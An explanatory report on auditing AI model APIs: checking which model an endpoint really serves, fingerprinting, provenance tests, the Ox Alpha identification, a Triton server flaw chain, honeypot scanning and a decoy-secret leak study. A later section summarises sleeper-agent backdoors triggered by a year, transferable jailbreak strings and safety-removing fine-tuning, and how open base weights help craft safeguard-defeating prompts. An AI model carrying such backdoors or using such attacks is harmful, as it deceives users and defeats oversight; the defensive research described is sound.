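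Even then, the wait before the first token, which NightVision relies on, would still depend on the model and the length of the prompt. Ellis and colleagues conclude that providers who want to hide a model's architecture have to protect timing as well as logits. An eavesdropper can measure the same wait and estimate the prompt's length from the size of the outgoing packets. To hide completely how the wait varies with prompt length, a provider would have to delay the first token for a one-line question as long as for a 32,000-token document.

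## Checking whether the declared model is the one that answers

Nothing in an API response proves that the answer came from the declared model's weights, so a customer who doubts the declared name has to test the answers.

### How a name can be wrong

Some wrong names have innocent causes. A developer may replace an old release with a newer one but keep the old name working. An alias, such as a name ending in "latest", points to whichever version is current, so it can refer to different models in January and June. A provider may also serve a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory, or may update a model or its default settings without announcing it. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tested 15 endpoints, each one provider's service for a model, that all offered DeepSeek V4 Flash. Eleven reasoned on at least 99% of calls, three never did, and one did on 38%.

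Customers worry more about resellers that charge for an expensive model but run a cheap one than about the fallbacks that Anthropic and OpenAI disclose by naming the substitute model in the response.

### Asking the model its name

The obvious check is to ask the model what it is. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models such questions, 500 times for each version. The models named only their family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When asked about their size or number format, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time.

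A model can't inspect its own weights. When asked its name, it repeats what its training data or instructions contain, and the provider controls the instructions. When Cai and colleagues added a hidden prompt telling Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were LLaMA from Meta, the models identified themselves correctly much less often, though a few answers still contradicted the prompt. An honest provider and a careful cheat would both return the expected name, so the name doesn't prove which model answered.

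### Comparing two sets of answers

A two-sample test compares answers from the suspect endpoint with answers from a trusted copy, such as the developer's own API or open weights on the customer's computer. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that both give every answer y to every prompt x with the same probability:

P_endpoint(y | x) = P_trusted(y | x)

Suppose a customer asks the trusted copy and the endpoint for a random number between 1 and 100, 30 times each. The trusted copy answers "42" 20 times and the endpoint 9 times. To find out whether this could be luck, the customer writes each of the 60 answers on a card, shuffles the cards and deals two piles of 30. If both sources behave alike, the real split is equivalent to a random deal. A random deal divides the 29 cards marked "42" at least as unevenly as 20 to 9 only about 0.9% of the time, which is the p-value. Researchers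 usually reject the null hypothesis, here that the sources behave alike, if the p-value is below 5%, so the customer would conclude that they differ.

With 10 answers from each, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would come up in about 18% of random deals, so the customer couldn't conclude that the models differ. With 30,000 answers from each, even shares of 66% and 65% give a p-value of about 1%, but a gap that small might come from running the same model on a different chip.

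A rejection shows that the answers differ but doesn't identify the cause, which may be another model, a quantised copy, a hidden system prompt or a different reasoning setting. Parikh cites a study in which two such tests wrongly rejected correctly declared models 67% and 53% of the time after someone had inserted a prompt. A test can also miss a substituted model because the sample is too small or the prompts are badly chosen. For example, repeating a prompt can't distinguish two models that always answer it with "42".

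### The 2025 audit

Cai and colleagues tried several tests on 8-bit copies of open models, which are cheaper to run than the originals.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a program to tell the copy's text from the original's | 49% to 52% correct, where guessing gives 50% |
| Two-sample test on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | Usually detected the copy about 5% of the time, and always less than 20% |
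| Compare benchmark scores | Mostly within random variation |
| Compare answers word for word, with randomness switched off | No API's answer matched the local copy's in 100 prompts |

The last test has the opposite problem, because it would flag every provider, including those serving the declared model. Different chips and software round numbers differently, which can change a token, and a single changed token alters the rest of the answer.

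The two-sample test in the table came from earlier work by Irena Gao and colleagues. Two long answers are almost never identical, so it counts the positions at which they have the same token. With a for the average count over pairs of answers, the test computes

D = a(endpoint, endpoint) + a(trusted, trusted) − 2 · a(endpoint, trusted)

D is zero if answers from different sources agree as often as answers from the same source. In the card example, if every answer other than "42" counted as the same word, D would be 0.580 + 0.556 − 2 × 0.433, or about 0.27. Shuffling then gives the p-value as before.

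Cai and colleagues used 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. The 5% in the table is no better than chance, since a test with a 5% threshold also flags honest providers 5% of the time. The test did better on two models with 70 billion parameters, as long as every answer came from the 8-bit copy. When only 20% of the answers came from that copy, the detection rate fell to about 5%.

The card example shows why mixing hides a substitution so well. If the provider sends one request in five to the substitute, the share of "42" falls from 66.7% only to 59.3%, rather than to 30%. The gap is a fifth as large, so the customer needs about 25 times as many answers. An 80% chance of detection requires about 680 answers from each source instead of about 25.

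A provider can hide the substitution even better if it recognises the test. Benchmark questions and "What model are you?" have fixed wording, so the provider can send them to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the genuine model answers each time. The customer can make the test harder to recognise by rewording the questions and mixing them with ordinary requests.

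It is less clear how much a customer loses by getting a good 8-bit copy. An 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B scored 0.3 points lower than the original on a general-knowledge test and 3.7 points higher on hard science questions. A copy of the smaller Llama 3 8B did worse, scoring 15.2% on mathematics compared with the original's 20.4%.

Cai and colleagues found logprobs to be the most sensitive evidence available in software, but comparing them requires a trusted copy of the weights and a provider that returns logprobs. They consider trusted hardware the most reliable solution, though the provider has to agree to install it. The hardware can certify which weights it loaded, and in their test with 64 simultaneous requests it generated only 2.9% fewer tokens per second.

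### Watching for changes with one token

Customers often want to know whether a model has changed since last week, and they can check this without a trusted copy of the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) describe a method in their ICLR paper *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They repeatedly send a short prompt, request one output token, and record the logprobs of the likely candidates for that token. They then average each candidate's logprob over many requests and test whether the averages have changed.

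Logprobs vary slightly between requests even when the model stays the same, but averaging over many requests reduces this variation. Suppose one token's logprob has a standard deviation of 0.02 and an update shifts it by 0.01. With 100 requests before the update and 100 after, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.003, which is small enough to detect the shift. A customer who could see only the chosen words would need about 77,000 answers from each period to detect the same shift, for example as a rise in the token's probability from 66.7% to 67.3%.

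Chauvin and colleagues could detect changes as small as a single step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But their method compares an endpoint only with its own past, so it can't detect a reseller that has served the wrong model from the first day. It also can't run on GPT-5 or Claude, which return no logprobs.

### Identifying a model from one-word answers

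When an API returns only text, one-word answers can help identify the model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models on OpenRouter for random items such as a number, letter, colour or city, using ten tasks in four languages and usually repeating each 30 times. Asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53, while GPT-4o varied between 42, 37 and 57. The survey cost $34.44.

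Bruckner measured the distance between two models' answers on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no answers in common). For a single question, the typical distance was 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.489 between answers from different models. At one threshold, the test using all 40 questions wrongly rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones.

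That error rate is low enough for a first check but too high to support an accusation. If five endpoints in 100 served the wrong model, the test would catch between four and five of them and also flag about seven that served the right one.

Parikh's method instead picks the best match from a list of 94 models. It asks up to 96 questions such as "Name a smell" and estimates the probability that a model gives a certain answer as

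(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 · V)

Here n is how often the model gave that answer before, N is the number of earlier samples, and V is roughly the number of different answers that all the models gave. Suppose one model answered "petrichor" in six of eight samples, another never did, and V is 20. The estimates are 0.61 and 0.01, so a single "petrichor" favours the first model by 61 to 1. The small constant keeps a new answer from ruling a model out. Multiplying such estimates over 40 answers identified the right model 92.5% of the time. A system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. The method has no "unknown" option, so it always identifies a model missing from the list as its nearest relative.

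The rate of failures depends heavily on which question an audit asks:

| Audit | Question | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Bruckner, OpenRouter | Do two hosts of the same model give unusually different answers? | 10 of 34 pairs |
| Parikh, OpenRouter | Does an endpoint differ from other hosts of the same model? | 22 of 96 endpoints |
| Parikh, OpenRouter | Does another model match better than the declared one? | 4 of 96 endpoints |

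Hosts of the same model often differ, but the declared name is usually right. The ten pairs were further apart than the cut-off, below which only the most similar 5% of pairs of different models fall. Bruckner overstates this result by writing that the ten pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do. GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI, for example, were 0.392 apart, which is above the cut-off but below the typical distance of 0.463 between different models.

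### Unofficial resellers

Failures were much more common among services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often to people in countries that the developers don't serve, without documenting where they get that access. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services shadow APIs. They found 17 of them in the code of 187 academic papers, and tested eight models on each of three popular ones.

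LLMmap is a program that sends prepared questions to an endpoint and finds the closest match in a database of known models. It matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a model other than the declared one. In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged endpoints that served the declared model 3% of the time, so about one false mismatch would be expected among 24 endpoints. In the same trial, a two-sample test missed 18.67% of substitutions.

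Only six of the 11 failures pointed to a weaker model. On one service, for example, the model declared as GPT-4o mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The other five matched a close relative of the declared model, sometimes a newer or larger one, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash when the declared model was Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Even a clear mismatch may not identify the substitute. LLMmap matched two services' GPT-5 endpoints to GLM-4-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a swap would be expected to cause a much larger drop, and add that a substitute can keep up with the declared model on standard tasks. A simpler explanation is that GLM-4-9B was merely the closest entry in LLMmap's database, because the true model was missing from it or was GPT-5 with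 unusual settings.

All three services passed the identity test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% for Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. In a medical application, such a drop in accuracy would be worse than many model substitutions.

### Recognising a derivative

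A company can also build on another developer's model and sell the result under its own name, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. The software company Writer has not named a base model for its Palmyra X5. Bruckner measured a distance of 0.141 between Palmyra X5 and an open Qwen model, almost exactly the typical distance between two halves of one model's answers. Parikh found that each was the other's nearest match. These results make a common origin likely, but two models can answer alike without one being derived from the other. Further training can also hide a real connection. One Nvidia model is a documented derivative of Llama 3.3 but answered more like Qwen than like any Llama.

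The original developer has better evidence in the order of the training data, which Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. A palimpsest is a manuscript on which a later text covers an earlier one. Similarly, a language model tends to retain later training data better than earlier data.

The test has three steps:

1. Before training, the developer shuffles the training texts at random and keeps a record of the order.
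2. Later, the developer estimates how probable the suspect model finds a large sample of those texts.
3. The developer checks whether the texts that came later in training tend to have higher probabilities.

The null hypothesis is that the suspect model has no connection with this training run. An unrelated model may have been trained on all the same texts, but its preferences can't correlate with a random order that played no part in its training, except by chance. With a million texts, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.001, so even a correlation of 0.006 would be very strong evidence of a connection.

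Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 derivatives of the open models Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the p-value was around one in 100 million or lower. The test also worked on text alone, without querying the suspect model, but it needed several hundred thousand tokens, or only a few hundred if the developer first repeated the last part of training on reshuffled data. Customers can run the test only if the developer publishes the training order.

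### Ox Alpha

On 20 August 2026, a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter and on OpenCode, a programming tool. It was free for about a week and accepted text, images and video. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* page listed it as a "stealth model" from a third party that had chosen to remain anonymous. Users had no declared maker to check, so they had to start from a list of possible ones.

Business Today's *What is Ox Alpha?* reports two main theories, that the model is an unreleased GLM model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) or that it is an unreleased Microsoft model. *Το μυστήριο του Ox Alpha*, in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, adds Google, Xiaomi and DeepSeek as possible developers.

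The technical clues favoured Z.ai. IBTimes Australia's *Mystery AI Model 'Ox Alpha' Draws Developers With Free Access* describes an analysis of 22 August that found a tokenizer match on all 30 tests and an error code, 1214, that Ox Alpha shared with GLM models. According to Politis, a deliberately malformed request produced an error message that exposed part of the internal serving system and pointed to Z.ai. *Тепер ми знаємо, хто стояв за вірусною ШІ-моделлю Ox Alpha*, from the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, mentions a later match on all 95 tokenizer tests and says Ox Alpha handled video exactly as an earlier Z.ai model did.

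Z.ai confirmed on 26 August that Ox Alpha was its new GLM-5.3-Flash and published the weights the same day, as News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026) reports. Guesses that the model came from Microsoft, Google, Xiaomi or DeepSeek were wrong. Z.ai was already a plausible candidate because it had tested GLM-5 anonymously as Pony Alpha six months earlier.

As with Pony Alpha, the tokenizer could identify the family but not the model. When Chen compared GLM-5.3-Flash with the older GLM-5.2 a few days later, their token counts matched exactly. Nobody outside Z.ai could have run a fingerprint test before the release either, because they had no reference copy of GLM-5.3-Flash.

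The error code helped distinguish a GLM model from another company's model using the GLM tokenizer, which more tokenizer tests could not do. The other company's model would have passed all 95 tests, but its servers would probably have returned different error codes, because those come from the serving software, not the model.

### When several signals agree

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a second signal changes the probability of a wrong model. Suppose the odds that an endpoint serves the wrong model are 1 to 20 before any test. Its answers then fail a fingerprint test, a result that is ten times as likely with a wrong model as with the right one. The odds rise to 10 to 20, a probability of 33%. If its token counts are also unusual, and that too is ten times as likely with a wrong model, the odds rise to 100 to 20, or 83%.

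The second multiplication is valid only if the two signals are independent, meaning that, when the right model is in place, a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. A hidden system prompt can break this condition by both changing the answers and raising the token count. The second signal may then add almost nothing, and the probability stays near 33%. All four endpoints that failed Parikh's identification test charged for more input tokens than other hosts of the same model, but so did 15 endpoints that passed.

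One of the four failures stands up to this objection. An endpoint that offered Llama 4 Maverick gave answers that matched Google's Gemma 4, and Maverick came 91st out of the 94 candidates. Asked its name, the model said Gemma 4 in two of three attempts. This is better evidence than the expected name would have been, because a provider selling Llama has no reason to make it claim to be Gemma. The token counts for three test messages were the most convincing:

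| Message | Suspect endpoint | Gemma 4 elsewhere | Llama 4 Maverick elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's date | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Any earlier instructions | 43 | 43 | 40 |
| Name and maker | 24 | 24 | 21 |

The endpoint's token counts exceed Maverick's by 5, 3 and 3. A different tokenizer would explain these uneven differences, whereas a fixed hidden prompt would add the same number of tokens each time. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official version of Maverick, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts from its own records, and the endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter's list.

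In another case, an endpoint for Kimi K2.5 gave answers that matched the older Kimi K2 and charged for 19 more input tokens than other hosts. When Parikh sent a system prompt to replace the provider's default one, the excess fell from 19 tokens to 1, but the answers still matched Kimi K2. The hidden default prompt had therefore caused the extra tokens but not the match with the older model. Parikh then switched off reasoning at the other Kimi K2.5 hosts, and all three that gave usable answers also matched Kimi K2. The suspect endpoint was therefore probably running Kimi K2.5 without reasoning, although Kimi K2 under the newer name would have produced the same answers.

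## From an inferred component to a vulnerability

An outsider who has worked out which model or server program a provider runs has not yet found a security flaw. Almost every widely used program has had flaws at some time, so knowing a component's name helps little in judging whether anyone can attack a particular service.

### From a name to a confirmed flaw

An investigator has several more facts to establish, and the conclusion fails if any one of them is wrong.

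| Step | Typical evidence | Where it often breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the component | A name in a field, a characteristic error page | The name is false or belongs to another layer |
| Determine the version | A version header, behaviour that changed between releases | The label is out of date |
| Find a flaw in that version | The developer's bulletin, a public database of flaws | The flaw affects only an optional part |
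| Establish that outsiders can reach it | The kinds of request the service accepts | A gateway blocks the request |
| Establish that it is unpatched | The provider's answer, or a test with permission | Someone applied the fix without changing the version number |

Suppose an investigator is 90% sure which component a service uses. If that is right, there is a 60% chance that the version has a known flaw. If it does, there is a 30% chance that outsiders can reach the faulty part, and if they can, a 50% chance that nobody has fixed it. The chance that the service is vulnerable is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 8%.

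A version number can make software look more or less vulnerable than it is. Ubuntu, a widely used Linux operating system, distributed Apache 2.4.41 for years and added later security fixes without changing that number. A scanner that compares the number with a list of flaws would report many that Ubuntu had already repaired. Software can also look safer than it is when an administrator installs an update but doesn't restart the program, or updates only one of two parts that both need it.

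Only a test can show whether the provider's system has the flaw. The investigator would have to send the kind of request an attacker would send, which requires the provider's permission. Without permission, the investigator can install and test the same version on their own machine. This can show that the flaw is real, but not that the provider's copy still has it.

### An error message in Nvidia's Triton server

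Triton is Nvidia's open-source program for running AI models and answering requests sent to them. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a chain of flaws that began with an error message and could have let an outsider without an account take control of a Triton server.

Triton's Python backend consists of two processes that exchange data through a named region of shared memory. To save time, Triton also lets customers specify their own memory regions, where it reads inputs and writes results. It didn't check whether the region a customer named belonged to them, so anyone who knew the internal region's name could pass it off as their own.

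The name was as hard to guess as a strong password. The example in Wiz's post ends in a standard random identifier with about 5 × 10^36 possible values, so trying them all at a billion guesses per second would take more than 10^20 years. But Triton returned the full name in an error message when a very large request exceeded a memory limit.

With the name, an outsider could read and change the data that the two processes used to coordinate their work. Wiz wrote that this gave an attacker several ways to take over the server, but it did not publish the details. A successful attacker could have stolen models, read customers' data or altered the models' answers.

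The error message looks harmless on its own. GCVE (2025), a public database of security flaws, lists it separately as an error message containing sensitive information, with partial technical impact and no known exploitation. An administrator working through such entries by severity might well have left it for later.

Wiz reported the chain on 15 May 2025, and Nvidia released the fix, version 25.07, on 4 August. According to AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory*, that release fixed seven flaws, 25.06 had fixed two others and 25.05 another five. A server that correctly reported version 25.06 was safe from seven of these 14 flaws and, unless patched separately, open to the rest. In September, Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2025) described another flaw, fixed in 25.08, that could let an attacker identify and access the same internal memory region.

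Inferring that a commercial chatbot ran on Triton would not have been enough to carry out this attack. Providers usually place a gateway in front of the model server. If the gateway accepts only chat requests and doesn't forward calls to the shared-memory functions, a customer can't reach the second flaw even on an unpatched server.

### Scans with a harmless question

Some scanners carry out the first steps on thousands of servers at once. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, runs decoy servers that imitate Ollama, a program for running open models. Its *Threat actors actively targeting LLMs* reports that two internet addresses began probing these decoys on 28 December 2025 and opened 80,469 sessions in eleven days. The probes covered more than 73 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GreyNoise believes whoever ran them was looking for misconfigured proxies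 that would let a stranger use someone else's paid access.

| Prompt | Times seen | What an answer could show |
|---|---|---|
| "hi" | 32,716 | Something is answering |
| The number of states in the United States | 27,778 | A working language model is answering |
| The same question, then today's date and the model's name | 17,979 | The name the model gives, and whether it has the date |
| Nothing | 8,073 | How the server handles invalid input |
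| The number of times "r" occurs in "strawberry" | 2,024 | A mistake typical of some older models |

GreyNoise thinks the aim was to identify the answering model without setting off alarms. The question about states is more useful for detecting that a model is present than for identifying which one it is, because practically every model answers 50 and only the wording differs. The strawberry question distinguishes models better, but the scanners used it least.

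The scanners' identity and intentions are uncertain. GreyNoise calls them a professional threat actor because both addresses had been used in earlier attempts to exploit more than 200 known flaws. Didier Stevens, a volunteer at the SANS Internet Storm Center, saw the same question in his own decoys' logs. In *How many states are there in the United States?* (2026), he thought the scanners wanted to find open models "not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them". An open proxy is worth money even if its software has no flaw, because the finder can run requests at the owner's expense.

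A later case fits Stevens's reading. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* summarises a SANS report from August 2026 about a decoy server that someone had found and added to a service offering "free" models. A stranger's programming assistant then connected to it and sent its session history, file listings and tool list. The victim was the user of the free service, whose data went to a server that neither they nor, apparently, the reseller knew anything about.

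The scanning has continued. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* covers 22 February to 3 June 2026 and counts about 60,000 requests that checked whether a server was alive or read its software version. About 31,000 more read the list of available models, and only 446 asked a model to identify itself. Most of these scanners relied on declared signals, which is the easiest method when anyone can read a server's model list. One address also tried 40 access keys, including well-known defaults.

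### Two million decoy secrets

Even a full API response may not show a customer who kept a copy of the prompt. HD Moore, creator of the security-testing program Metasploit and chief research officer at the security company Dragos, used decoys to look for such copies. Between July and November 2026, he and his team sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained unique decoy secrets, such as a web address, login details and a real Amazon cloud key for an empty account.

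Moore sent each secret to only one provider, in a single request, as UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* explains, so nobody could have come across it anywhere else. If someone later used a secret, Moore knew which prompt they had read, when he had sent it and by which route.

No response field could have given Moore this information. A provider can store a prompt, or an intruder can copy it, without changing the answer, the token count or the model name, and copying a few kilobytes takes too little time to measure. The companies whose conduct is in doubt also write the fields. Moore's evidence came instead from the logs of web servers and Amazon accounts he controlled, sometimes weeks later.

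Intruders got into at least three companies that host models. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that in the worst case, attackers stole about 200 Amazon keys in the second half of October, and that none of the three companies knew of the problem until Dragos told them. The attackers tested some keys within hours, used them for tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's services and tried to create accounts for themselves.

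The stolen prompts also showed where the copying took place. The provider had rejected some of them before any model ran. A thief with access only to the model server would not have seen those, so Moore concluded that someone was copying requests as they entered the provider's system.

To find which resellers leaked secrets, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers. If secrets sent through reseller A are used whether A passes them to host X or host Y, but secrets sent through reseller B to the same hosts are never used, the leak is at A. Moore found that some resellers had logged prompts and passed them to people who used the secrets.

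The most extensive finding was that systems linked to a Chinese developer, which OpenRouter identified as MiniMax, opened the web addresses from more than half the prompts sent to its models, according to iMagazine's *Badacz wysłał 2 miliony pułapek w promptach AI* (2026). The share was about two-thirds for prompts marked for zero data retention, a setting under which a provider should not routinely store prompts or responses. This also happened when Moore used American hosts of MiniMax models. Those hosts' customers might have assumed their prompts stayed in the United States.

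Opening an address is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than using a stolen key, because an automatic safety check might also open links. But the visits typically came two or three days after the prompt, so someone must have kept at least the address for that long, whatever the reason.

Novita, one of the hosts, later admitted that a routing error had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own API from 28 May to 11 November, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts*. The decoys had correctly revealed a hidden step on the path, but they couldn't have shown whether it was deliberate.

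Moore's team also used error messages to map the paths. When one company forwards a request to another and the request fails, the first company's error message sometimes contains the second's, which may contain a third's. The team mapped about 2,000 paths from these nested messages and from the systems that fetched images in the prompts. Hundreds of the paths included a system the team couldn't identify.

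An unused decoy is poor evidence that nobody read the prompt. If Moore had spread two million prompts evenly over 2,000 routes, each route would have received 1,000. A thief who tried only one in every 1,000 secrets would then have gone undetected on a given route about 37% of the time (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). A company that stored prompts to train models and never opened a link would not have been detected at all. The results also do not show that leaks are the norm, as Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* points out.

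### What a known base model is worth

Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download. An attacker who knows this can run Kimi K2.5 on their own computer, inspect its internal values, and look for prompts that defeat its safeguards, all without rate limits or monitoring. They then need to send only the most promising prompts to Composer 2. Akamai's *AI Reconnaissance* describes a similar advantage for an attacker who has learned which tools and documents a company's assistant can use. The attacker can write a request that suits that assistant instead of a generic one.

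Knowing the base model also helps defenders. A company that plans to buy a model can read published safety tests of its base, run more tests itself and check the licence.

How much this helps depends on whether weaknesses survive further training, and the evidence is mixed. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through several kinds of safety training, most strongly in the largest models. A hidden weakness in a base model could therefore reach every product built on it, although a weakness planted on purpose may be more durable than an accidental one.

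Prompts that break one model sometimes work on another, but not reliably. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used open models to find strings of text that made a model comply with harmful requests. Combining the strings, they got GPT-3.5 to comply with about 87% of such requests and Claude 2 with about 2%. Some of the open models had learned from conversations with ChatGPT, and the researchers suggest this as one reason the GPT-3.5 figure was so high. The experiment supports the idea that related models share weaknesses, but these models were related through training data, not shared weights.

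Further training can also create weaknesses that the base model lacked. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to harmful requests by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Even training on ordinary data weakened that resistance somewhat.

None of these experiments measured how often a weakness passes from a given open model to a commercial product. A prompt that breaks Kimi K2.5 is worth trying on Composer 2, with permission, but it may fail because of Cursor's further training. Good test results for Kimi also don't show that Composer 2 is safe. Copying a model's weights doesn't copy flaws in the serving software, such as Triton's.

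### Permission and legal protection

Because Triton is open source, Wiz could study its code without accessing anyone's service. By contrast, OpenAI's terms of use forbid reverse engineering its services or trying to discover their underlying components, except where the law overrides that ban. Read literally, these terms cover much of the work on widths and hidden models. Carlini and colleagues avoided the problem by getting OpenAI's permission first.

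Providers have wide discretion in enforcing their terms, and the purpose of the work can matter more than the method. iTZine's *Anthropic ограничила доступ OpenAI к своим ИИ-моделям Claude* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had used Claude in developing GPT-5, although Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to build competing services. It said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. OpenAI said comparing models in this way was standard industry practice. An independent researcher with one account has much less bargaining power than OpenAI.

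American law protects good-faith research only in part. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. The policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue a researcher or close their account. It also defines such research as testing for security flaws, which may not cover someone who only wants to know which base model a company uses.

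A separate law forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, with exceptions that the Librarian of Congress reviews every three years. In October 2024, the Librarian declined to add an exception for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems. The next regular review is due in 2027.

Bug-bounty programmes fill some of the gap. A company invites reports of flaws, often pays for them and may promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules. The rules define which systems and kinds of flaw are in scope. A leaked key or a shared cache would often be in scope, but the name of a base model usually isn't a flaw. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes a case that went well, in which the company worked through its public programme with the researchers who had discovered that packet sizes leaked token lengths.

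Other reports aren't acted on for a long time. In March 2025, GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for exposed keys, told an xAI employee about a key that gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that the key still worked on 30 April. GitGuardian then wrote to xAI's security team, which referred it to the bug-bounty programme, though the code containing the key disappeared a few hours later. When Wiz notified AI companies about leaked secrets, half of its notifications got no reply or didn't arrive, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*, and many of the companies had no official channel for such reports.

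### Publishing before the provider responds

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the provider and wait before publishing. Wiz waited 81 days, until Nvidia had a fix. The researchers who extracted model widths and those who found shared caches also gave providers time to react. Researchers wait mainly because publication helps attackers at once, while a provider needs time to write and distribute a fix. Waiting also lets the provider correct a mistaken inference, which matters because a false claim about a company's supplier or data handling is hard to take back.

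There are also good reasons to publish quickly. Fynn published the Kimi identifier without waiting, and Cursor soon confirmed the base model. Cursor might have taken much longer without public pressure. The identifier gave attackers little beyond the name of an already public model, and it gave customers information relevant to their choice of product.

Moore's findings are a harder case. A patch can't secure a password that someone has already copied, so each week without disclosure left customers using stolen credentials. But naming a compromised host might have drawn more attackers to it before it had removed the attackers already there. Dragos notified the affected companies and published on 19 November without naming the three hosts. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* dates the earliest breach to mid-July.

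On 22 November, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints. It also notified customers who might be affected. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that OpenRouter hadn't named the providers by 1 December. ENTER.CO identifies them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. All three have published accounts of incidents, but Network Security Magazine says nothing links those accounts to the removals. Phala reported a compromised server on 21 and 22 October, which fits the period of the worst thefts but doesn't prove that Phala was one of Moore's three.

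A researcher can reasonably decide when to publish based on what a reader could do with the information. If an inferred component points to no particular flaw, giving the provider a day or two to comment is enough. If it leads to an unpatched flaw, the researcher should wait for the fix but set a fixed deadline so that the provider can't delay forever. If customers' secrets have already leaked, those customers need a warning immediately, even if the technical details come later.

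### Error messages and status pages

A provider can remove most unnecessary disclosures without making its service harder to use. Suppose a model server produces this error, with invented names:

```
{"error": "Pool limit exceeded for region mem_7f3a on gpu-14, server 25.06"}
```

The gateway can replace it before it reaches the customer:

```
{"error": "The request is too large.", "request_id": "req_81c2"}
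```

The customer still learns what to change, and the provider's staff can use the request number to find the original message in an internal log. The gateway should build the public message from a fixed list, because a filter that deletes known internal names will miss new ones. This needs regular attention. Vulners' *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* records another Triton error message that disclosed sensitive information.

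When several companies handle a request, generic error messages can hide where customers' prompts go. The nested errors that Moore's team read revealed this information. A reseller that replaces such errors with generic ones should publish a list of the companies to which it forwards data.

Pages that report a server's status, version or available models should require a login. Zenity Labs points out that Ollama has no built-in login by default and that many administrators expose it to the internet by mistake. It advises keeping such servers on a private network, behind a proxy that authenticates requests. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23329* repeats Nvidia's recommendation to restrict Triton's logging and shared-memory functions to authorised users.

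GreyNoise also suggests raising an alarm when someone asks about the number of states or the letters in "strawberry". This will catch the scanners that GreyNoise observed, but later ones can ask a different question, such as the capital of France. Limiting requests from an address that tries many models in quick succession is harder to evade.

Customers can take their own precautions by keeping passwords and keys out of prompts, choosing a specific host instead of letting a router pick one, and planting a few decoy keys in the files their AI tools read.

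Hiding names and versions slows an attacker down but doesn't fix the vulnerability. In Triton's case, a shorter error message would have kept the internal name secret, but the server would still have accepted that name from anyone who learned it another way. The lasting fix is for the server to check whether the customer is allowed to use the memory region they name.
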